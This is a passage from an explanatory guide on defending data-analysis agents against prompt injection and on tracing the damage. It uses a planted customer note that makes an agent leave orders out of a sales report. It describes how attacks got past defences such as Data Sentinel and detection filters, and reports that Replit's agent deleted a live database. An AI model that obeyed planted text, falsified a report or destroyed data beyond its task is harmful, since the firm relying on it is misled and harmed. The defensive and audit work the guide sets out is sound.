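AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The rates in the table come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

Nasr and colleagues ran a competition in which more than 500 participants together broke every scenario in a selected set. The automated search succeeded 69% of the time on the same set.

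The attack on a defence called Data Sentinel comes closest to falsifying a report. Before a model reads the untrusted text, Data Sentinel gives it a secret word to repeat, then flags the text if the model fails to repeat the word. The attackers got past this test and also made the main model do a different job, such as sorting messages into spam and normal when the user had asked whether they were positive or negative. The main model did the attacker's job with over 80% accuracy. In the published example, the planted text redefined the task instead of telling the model to abandon it. A note that redefined revenue as "orders already paid for" could change the sales report in the same way.

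These results are a worst case. The automated attackers had plenty of computing power, and those attacking filters saw the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a customer would never see. Current models also resist planted commands much better than many of the models in these tests.

Some newer defences have been tested against adaptive attacks from the start. AttriGuard checks each tool call by rerunning the step with a version of the outside text that keeps the information but weakens any commands. If the agent no longer makes the call, AttriGuard attributes the original call to an injection. No fixed attack succeeded in its developers' tests. Under an adaptive attack based on Nasr's method, the success rate was 6.6% with Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% for rival defences. AttriGuard reduced usefulness by about 3% and doubled the number of tokens.

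AttriGuard might catch the original customer's note, since the agent would probably write its script without the filter if the note's command were weaker. But He, Zhu and colleagues exclude attacks that work only through the text a model writes, such as a biased review of a paper, and cases in which the user lets outside text fully determine an action. If the manager tells the agent to leave out any orders the notes identify as replacements, the defence does not cover a note that falsely calls an order a replacement.

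A filter can still be worth having because it is easy to add and, according to Nasr and colleagues, useful against unsophisticated attacks. But if it flagged 1% of honest notes, somebody would have to read about 120 of them each quarter. Unlike the one-note-at-a-time design, a filter also does not limit the damage from a note that gets through.

### Restricting files and memory

File permissions protect the material around the calculation and, like Lockdown Mode, don't depend on a model recognising an attack. Four settings cover most of what the sales agent needs:

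| Setting | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can read the order file but not change it | Altered or deleted orders | The agent has to clean a copy |
| The agent saves its work in a separate output folder | Overwritten reports and changes to shared data | Somebody has to move the finished files |
| Each report starts in a new sandbox | Leftover scripts that alter later files | Slower starts |
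| The assistant stores no memory | False rules that carry over from earlier sessions | The manager has to repeat preferences |

A database can enforce the read-only rule by giving the agent an account that can run queries but not change records. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that databases already offer such access controls, and that database query languages expose a system to fewer risks than general-purpose code.

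A background script like the one in Park's demonstration could still alter files in the output folder, so the software should copy each finished file to a place the agent can't reach and then shut down the sandbox. It should also keep new files out of the firm's shared data until somebody approves them, since Wang's team used a single upload to mislead analysts who queried the data later.

If the manager doesn't want to repeat the same preferences every quarter, the firm can keep them in a short settings file that the agent can read but only staff can edit. That file is also a good place for the approved exchange rate and the firm's definition of revenue.

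Permissions can't correct the current report, because the agent only needs to read the order file to arrive at €4.44 million. They also don't make the output safe to reuse, because a falsified formula in the saved workbook remains there after the workbook is moved to a protected folder.

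## Checking a report and tracing a suspected falsification

A protected folder can still contain a false workbook, so somebody has to check the figures before the firm acts on them. The best starting point is the source ledger, the original record of transactions, which the agent can't change.

### Control totals

A reviewer with access to the ledger can look up the number of orders and the revenue in each region:

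```sql
SELECT region, COUNT(*) AS orders, SUM(amount) AS revenue
FROM ledger
WHERE order_date BETWEEN '2026-07-01' AND '2026-09-30'
GROUP BY region;
```

The query doesn't use the customers' notes or involve the agent. It finds 12,000 orders worth €4.80 million across the four regions. Accountants call such figures control totals. The agent's report covers 11,100 orders worth €4.44 million, so the reviewer knows something is wrong before opening the agent's script.

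The count can reveal errors that the sum misses. If the agent left out the 900 orders and added €360,000 to one other order, the sum would match the ledger but the count would be 900 short.

Neither figure helps if planted text makes the agent assign the 900 orders to West instead of leaving them out:

| Region | Ledger (€ million) | Orders left out (€ million) | Orders moved to West (€ million) |
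|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| South | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| East | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| West | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.56 |
| Total | 4.80 | 4.44 | 4.80 |
| Number of orders | 12,000 | 11,100 | 12,000 |

The firm would close East in both cases, so the reviewer has to compare regional totals too. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for audits of US public companies, similarly states in *AS 1105*, its standard on evidence, that the relevance of evidence depends partly on how detailed it is. The standard doesn't bind a manager checking an internal report, but the reasoning still applies.

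A correct report can also differ from the ledger, for instance because the manager asked the agent to exclude free replacements. The agent should then list the order numbers it left out, and the reviewer should look for each cancellation or replacement in the firm's own records. If a customer's note is the only evidence that 900 orders don't count, the €360,000 difference remains unexplained.

If the manager only wants revenue by region, the query already gives the answer and the agent adds little. Control totals are more useful when the agent has a harder task, such as sorting orders into product groups based on their descriptions. The group totals should still add up to €4.80 million, although a correct sum doesn't show that each order is in the right group.

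### Sampling from the ledger

To check individual orders, the reviewer needs a table of the orders the agent counted. Looking up a sample of its rows in the ledger won't reveal the 900 missing orders, because the table omits them. If the reviewer picked 40 rows, all 40 would match, because the 11,100 orders in the table are genuine and have the right amounts.

The reviewer should instead draw 40 orders from the ledger and look for them in the agent's table. Auditors call this a test of completeness. Sampling from the agent's table is a test of existence, which can reveal counted orders that never happened, such as one forged in a customer's note. *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on audit sampling, warns that sampling recorded items can't reveal omitted ones. It suggests sampling shipping documents to find unrecorded sales, which would also help if the ledger itself were incomplete.

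With 900 of 12,000 orders missing, each draw has a 7.5% chance of finding one. The chance that 40 draws find at least one is

1 − (1 − 900 ÷ 12,000)⁴⁰ ≈ 96%.

The chance is about 79% with 20 draws and about 99% with 60. In a PCAOB example, an auditor who can tolerate a 5% rate of failures in a company's checks finds none in 60 items, and the PCAOB considers the remaining risk acceptably low. If the true rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would contain no failures about 4.6% of the time.

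A sample is better for detecting a problem than for measuring its size. Suppose three of the 40 sampled orders are missing from the agent's table and are worth €1,200 in total. The sample is one three-hundredth of the ledger, so the projected error is 300 × €1,200 = €360,000. That happens to equal the true error, but another sample of 40 might easily contain one missing order or six, which at the same average value would give €120,000 or €720,000.

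Simple random sampling is likely to miss an error concentrated in one order. If the agent recorded a single €400,000 order as €40,000, the report would again be €360,000 short, but a random sample of 40 orders would have only a 0.33% chance of including that order. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine individually any item that could cause an intolerable error by itself. For East, an error is intolerable above €200,000, the difference between its true sales and the closure limit, so the reviewer should check every order of at least that amount.

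The reviewer could also give large orders a higher chance of selection. One way is to keep a running total of the ledger and pick whichever order contains each 120,000th euro. This selects 40 points in €4.80 million and always includes any order worth at least €120,000. The reviewer has to use the ledger's amounts, because the agent's table lists the altered order at only €40,000.

Sampling each region separately also helps if the error is likely to be in a small region. If the average order is worth €400 in every region, East has 2,250 orders, of which 900 (40%) are missing. Ten draws from each region would find at least one missing order 99.4% of the time. If the 900 missing orders were instead in South, the largest region, the chance would be about 94%, slightly lower than with 40 draws from the whole ledger.

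When both tables contain order numbers, software can compare all 12,000 orders in seconds, so no sample is necessary. The PCAOB lists effective automation among the reasons to test every item. Sampling is still useful when a person has to do the comparison, for instance between an order and a signed delivery note.

### Separate code and a run without the notes

Running the agent's script again would reproduce €4.44 million, because its arithmetic is correct. The PCAOB distinguishes recalculation, which checks the arithmetic, from reperformance, which independently repeats the whole procedure. To reperform the sales report, someone would write new code from the manager's original request without looking at the agent's script. They could also use last year's script if people have already checked it.

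The reviewer can also rerun the agent on a copy of the order file without the notes column. If the total rises to €4.80 million, the original result probably depended on the notes. This is an easy way to use the design that hides untrusted text from the model, and the main run can still read the notes if the task requires it.

Matching totals are less informative, because the notes may have had no effect or both runs may have relied on the same false README. The reviewer should therefore remove other free text, including hidden sheets and cell comments. Even if the totals differ, the reviewer should investigate why, because accurate notes about replacements also change the total and the agent may have made a random mistake in one of the runs.

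*AgentSentry* (2026) is a defence that makes a similar comparison while the agent is running. It replays a step several times with the original tool result and with a cleaned version, then compares the actions the agent proposes. It doesn't let the replays change anything.

### Planted test records

A reviewer can add invented orders to a copy of the file and check whether the agent counts them. In the sales example, the agent's script left out East's orders for September. If the reviewer adds one €400 order for each region and month, 12 in all, the agent's table should include all of them. The one for East in September will be missing, which shows the region and month the script filtered out.

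Test records work less reliably if the planted text lists particular order numbers, because the script will keep orders that aren't on the list. If an attack removed 900 of East's 2,250 orders at random, a single test record would have a 40% chance of being removed. With five test records in East, the chance of losing at least one would be 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%.

The invented orders should have ordinary customer names and never enter the real ledger. The final report must also exclude them, since 12 orders of €400 would add €4,800 to revenue. An insider who knows about the test can write an injection that leaves the invented orders unchanged, so their details should change each quarter.

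### Exchange rates and other outside values

If West invoices in dollars, a control total in dollars will match the order file even when the agent converts the amounts at a false rate. The agent should therefore list every value it took from outside the ledger and the source of each. A reviewer who sees €0.68 per dollar can check a central bank's published rate and find that the rate should be €0.86.

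Auditors now have a specific rule for electronic information that a company receives from outside. It applies to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, according to PCAOB's *Release No. 2025-004* (2025). An auditor has to understand where the information came from and how the company handled it, then test whether the company modified it or test the controls that should prevent changes.

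Those tests might not catch the false exchange rate in the Krendola file, because the rate would have been there when the buyer received the file, and the buyer would have changed nothing. The PCAOB's *AS 2310* also describes evidence from a knowledgeable external source as generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone. Krendola is external and knows its own prices, but it profits from a false rate. For each outside value, the reviewer needs a source that doesn't profit from it.

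### A second model that reads the same text

A firm might ask another model to check the report, but both models would read the same hostile sales note, so their errors probably wouldn't be independent. If the note misled each model 5% of the time and the errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.25% of cases. If the note misled the second model in 44% to 81% of the cases where it misled the first, the rate at which attacks on Opus 4.5 carried over to other models in the Gray Swan competition, both would be wrong in about 2% to 4% of cases.

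The same problem arises in peer review. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) mentions that AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference, is using a language model to review each submission for its 2026 meeting. If a paper contains a hidden request for praise, a second model that reads the whole paper will read the request too. Under the PCAOB's general rule, more evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality.

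A second model is more useful if it reads different material, such as the manager's request and the agent's script without its comments. It might then flag the script's removal of East's September orders. It will probably still raise some false alarms. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used a model from another vendor, alongside checks by ordinary code, to review simulations of real agent accidents. Together, the model and the code checks rejected all 8 faulty simulations but also 11 of the 18 sound ones.

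### Checking a written summary

Suppose the manager asks for a summary of what customers complained about in their notes. The ledger has no control total for complaints, but the reviewer can still test for existence by looking for notes that support each claim in the summary, and for completeness by drawing notes at random from the original file and checking whether the summary covers them.

If 5% of the 12,000 notes complain about late delivery, a random sample of 60 will contain three such notes on average, and at least one about 95% of the time. A summary that doesn't mention late delivery would then look suspicious. If only one note reports a dangerous fault, the sample has a 0.5% chance of including it. Software should therefore also search all the notes for words such as "fire" or "injury".

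Checking only the claims in a summary can miss a serious distortion. *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a product review with a planted command that makes a model summarise the product as useless, regardless of the other reviews. A reader checking that claim could find one review that supports it, but would need to sample from all the reviews to see that this one was unrepresentative.

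A summary with numbers is easier to check. If a model labels each note separately and ordinary software counts the labels, the counts should add up to 12,000, and a person can check a sample of the labels.

### Preserving the evidence

Suppose the control totals have exposed the €4.44 million report. Before anyone tries to fix it, the firm should tell people to stop using it and save the material that could explain the error, since the sandbox may disappear when the session ends:

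| Material to save | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Every file the agent could open | All the text that could have influenced the result |
| The context, including tool calls and results | Which notes the model actually read |
| The script and the finished workbook | Which step changed the figure |
| The assistant's memory | Whether a false rule came from an earlier session |
| The request, model version and settings | How to repeat the run |

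Ordinary logs may not contain enough detail to trace a falsification. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes a case in which GPT-Researcher, an open-source program, produced a research report with incorrect information. The analyst considered three possible causes: a model error, altered web pages and a poisoned collection of documents. The log pointed to the documents but didn't record the function calls that loaded them. Even after the analyst used the log to narrow the search, the false text could have entered at any of 1,518 places in the program's code.

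Cai and colleagues built a tool that found the right place in the code in all eight incidents they tested. However, it only covers programs in which ordinary code sets the order of the steps, not agents that choose their own next step. Their advice on logging is useful for any agent. If the program records a file's name just before loading it, an investigator can find the exact file to remove among hundreds.

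The investigator then compares file hashes. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file's contents, and changing even one digit in the file produces a different hash. If the order file has the same hash in the sandbox as when it left the ledger, nobody altered it in between, but its text may still be untrustworthy. In the sales example, the hashes match because the customer's note was already in the ledger. A different hash doesn't prove an attack, since opening and saving a workbook can also change it.

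Guidance on data integrity has a similar limit. NIST's 2020 guide *Data Integrity* calls for systems that can detect a problem, monitor files for changes, keep logs, contain the damage and support an investigation. All of these help here, but NIST wrote the guide for ransomware and other destructive events. A file-change monitor would have detected nothing unusual in the order file.

### Removing one document at a time

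To find the cause, the investigator repeats the original run and then removes one source of text at a time. The model's response to a note varies, so the investigator should repeat each version many times, each time in a fresh sandbox with the assistant's memory restored to its original contents.

Wang, Alam and colleagues used this method on an accident from July 2025, when Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database. According to the report, this happened because development work shared that database. The team built one version in which the software tests used the live database and another in which they used a temporary one. Current models wiped the live data in about half of the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 runs with the temporary one.

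For the sales report, 20 runs of each version might give these results:

| Text removed | Runs that report €0.54 million for East |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 of 20 |
| README | 11 of 20 |
| Distributor's spreadsheet | 13 of 20 |
| Customers' notes | 0 of 20 |

The small differences for the README and the spreadsheet could easily be due to chance. But if the notes had no effect, the probability that all 12 false results would fall in the runs with notes would be about 1 in 44,000 (Fisher's exact test). If the false figure kept appearing no matter what the investigator removed, a fault in the agent or its program would become more likely.

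The effect in this example is easy to detect because the failure rate is 60%. If the note worked only 5% of the time, there would be a 36% chance of seeing no false figures in 20 runs, and it would take 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A few correct reruns therefore don't rule out a document as the cause. Even five false results in 100 runs with the notes and none in 100 without them would occur about 3% of the time by chance.

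Testing many documents can also flag a harmless one by chance. If an investigator tests 20 harmless documents and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The firm should test any flagged document again in a second set of runs before accusing anyone.

Replaying only part of the run can save time. *ReplayRCA* (2026) measures how well models diagnose failed agents. It resets the environment to its exact state before a chosen step, replaces the agent's action and lets the agent continue, repeating this several times. An investigator could start just after the agent printed the notes and replace that output with a version that omits them. All these results apply only to the model used in the reruns. If the provider has since replaced the original model, a failure to reproduce the error doesn't show that the note was harmless in September.

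### Finding the planted text

Once the notes are under suspicion, the investigator can find the planted text by repeatedly halving the set of notes to search. In each round, they blank half of those notes, keep the orders themselves, and run the agent 20 times. If the false figure still appears, the planted text is among the remaining notes. Otherwise, it is probably among the blanked ones. If the log shows that the model read only 32 notes, five rounds (100 runs) will identify the right one. Without the log, searching 12,000 notes takes up to 14 rounds (280 runs).

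The search becomes harder if the attacker planted more than one text. Suppose notes A and B are both false. Either might be enough to mislead the agent, or it might need both:

| Notes left in the file | East if either note is enough | East if the agent needs both |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | €0.54 million | €0.54 million |
| A only | €0.54 million | €0.90 million |
| B only | €0.54 million | €0.90 million |
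| Neither | €0.90 million | €0.90 million |

If either of two notes is enough to make the agent falsify its result, removing one at a time leaves the result false, and both notes appear harmless. Testing the agent with each note alone solves that problem but misses a falsification that requires both.

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) measured both weaknesses. When the same instruction was planted five times in long documents, removing one passage at a time found only 13% to 18% of the planted passages, while testing each passage alone found 77% to 83%. When two planted texts worked only together, testing each passage alone found 14% of them.

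Their own method found 95% in that case. It divides the text into groups, estimates how much each group contributes in combination with others, discards the weakest groups and splits the rest. The investigator removes the passages it finds, runs the model again and repeats the search if the false answer remains. With ten planted instructions, the method needed 2.11 searches on average. These experiments used small models and attacks that caused wrong answers to questions, so the rates may differ for an agent that writes a script.

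Asking a model to cite the text an answer was based on is quicker but less reliable. When GPT-4o did this for a smaller model's answers to one set of questions, it identified 88% of the false documents responsible. When each false document also contained a request not to cite it, the share fell to 50%.

AttnTrace takes about 10 seconds per answer, compared with more than 100 for TracLLM, but it needs access to the model's attention weights. These are internal numbers that indicate how strongly the model connects one piece of text with another. If the firm can't see inside its commercial model, the investigator can use an open model instead, but will then learn what influenced the open model rather than the commercial one.

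PromptLocate looks for planted commands first and then for false data near them, so it could miss a false exchange rate that has no command nearby. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces an attack backwards from a suspicious tool call, and in 94% of cases it finds where the attack entered. It does not cover attacks that affect only the final answer. In the sales example, an investigator would have to recognise the agent's script as suspicious before tracing the attack.

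### Recovering from a false report

The firm now has to find everything that used the false figure. It can start with the people who received the report, but the €0.54 million may also be in board slides, budgets and another agent's files. Searching for "0.54", "540,000" and "4.44" will find direct copies but not the 40% fall that the budget agent calculated, so the investigator also needs to trace which files and formulas used the workbook.

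The firm deals with any decisions based on the falsified report before it cleans up. If it has announced the closure of East, someone has to tell the people responsible that the region actually sold €0.90 million. If it has only frozen hiring, it can lift the freeze the same day.

The investigator should then check other reports that used the order file, and other files from the same customer or supplier. The PCAOB advises auditors that fraud ordinarily calls for a broader review than an error does.

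Restoring yesterday's backup of the order file would bring the planted note back. The firm should keep the original file as evidence and give the agent a copy without the note. Rebuilding the workbook from the ledger is safer than correcting one cell, because a false formula would repeat the error next quarter. If the planted text was in a shared document collection, the firm has to both remove the file and update the search index.

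The assistant's memory also needs clearing, since a rule stored in one session can falsify a later report made from clean files. Cai and colleagues point out that poisoning and its effect can occur in separate runs, and that an attacker may alter a document outside the program. A firm that deletes its logs after 30 days may be unable to find the session in which the assistant stored the false rule that affected a quarterly report.

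The investigator should check the corrected report against the same control totals as the false one. The investigator can then add the planted text to the firm's regular tests to see whether the next version of the agent still follows it.

### What the evidence can show about intent

Reruns can show that a note changed the figure, but not why somebody wrote it. In the original example, the wording is strong evidence of intent, because a customer has no innocent reason to tell an AI to leave 900 other orders out of the firm's revenue. Hidden formatting and a request to keep quiet about the change would strengthen the case.

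A false exchange rate is more ambiguous, because someone could type 0.68 instead of 0.86 by accident. An accident would be harder to believe if four files from the same supplier contained different errors that all favoured the supplier. If honest errors were independent and equally likely to help or hurt the supplier, all four would help it only one time in 16. But the errors might have a common cause, since a supplier that reuses a faulty template will repeat the same mistake every time.

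Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm collected by Wang, Alam and colleagues, 62 involved no attacker. Most of these cases came from public reports of agents taking harmful actions, so the share may differ when the problem is a wrong figure. Still, investigators have good reason to consider an innocent explanation first, particularly as ordinary mistakes probably outnumber sabotaged reports in most firms.

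Establishing who wrote the text is a separate problem. Jia and colleagues suggest that finding a planted review can lead to the account that posted it. But the account's owner may not have written the note. Someone may have stolen the owner's password, or a salesperson may have typed the note while taking an order by phone. Login records and an interview might settle this, but rerunning the agent won't. If those records no longer exist, the firm can still conclude that the note caused the false total and came through a particular customer's account, without claiming to know who wrote it or why.
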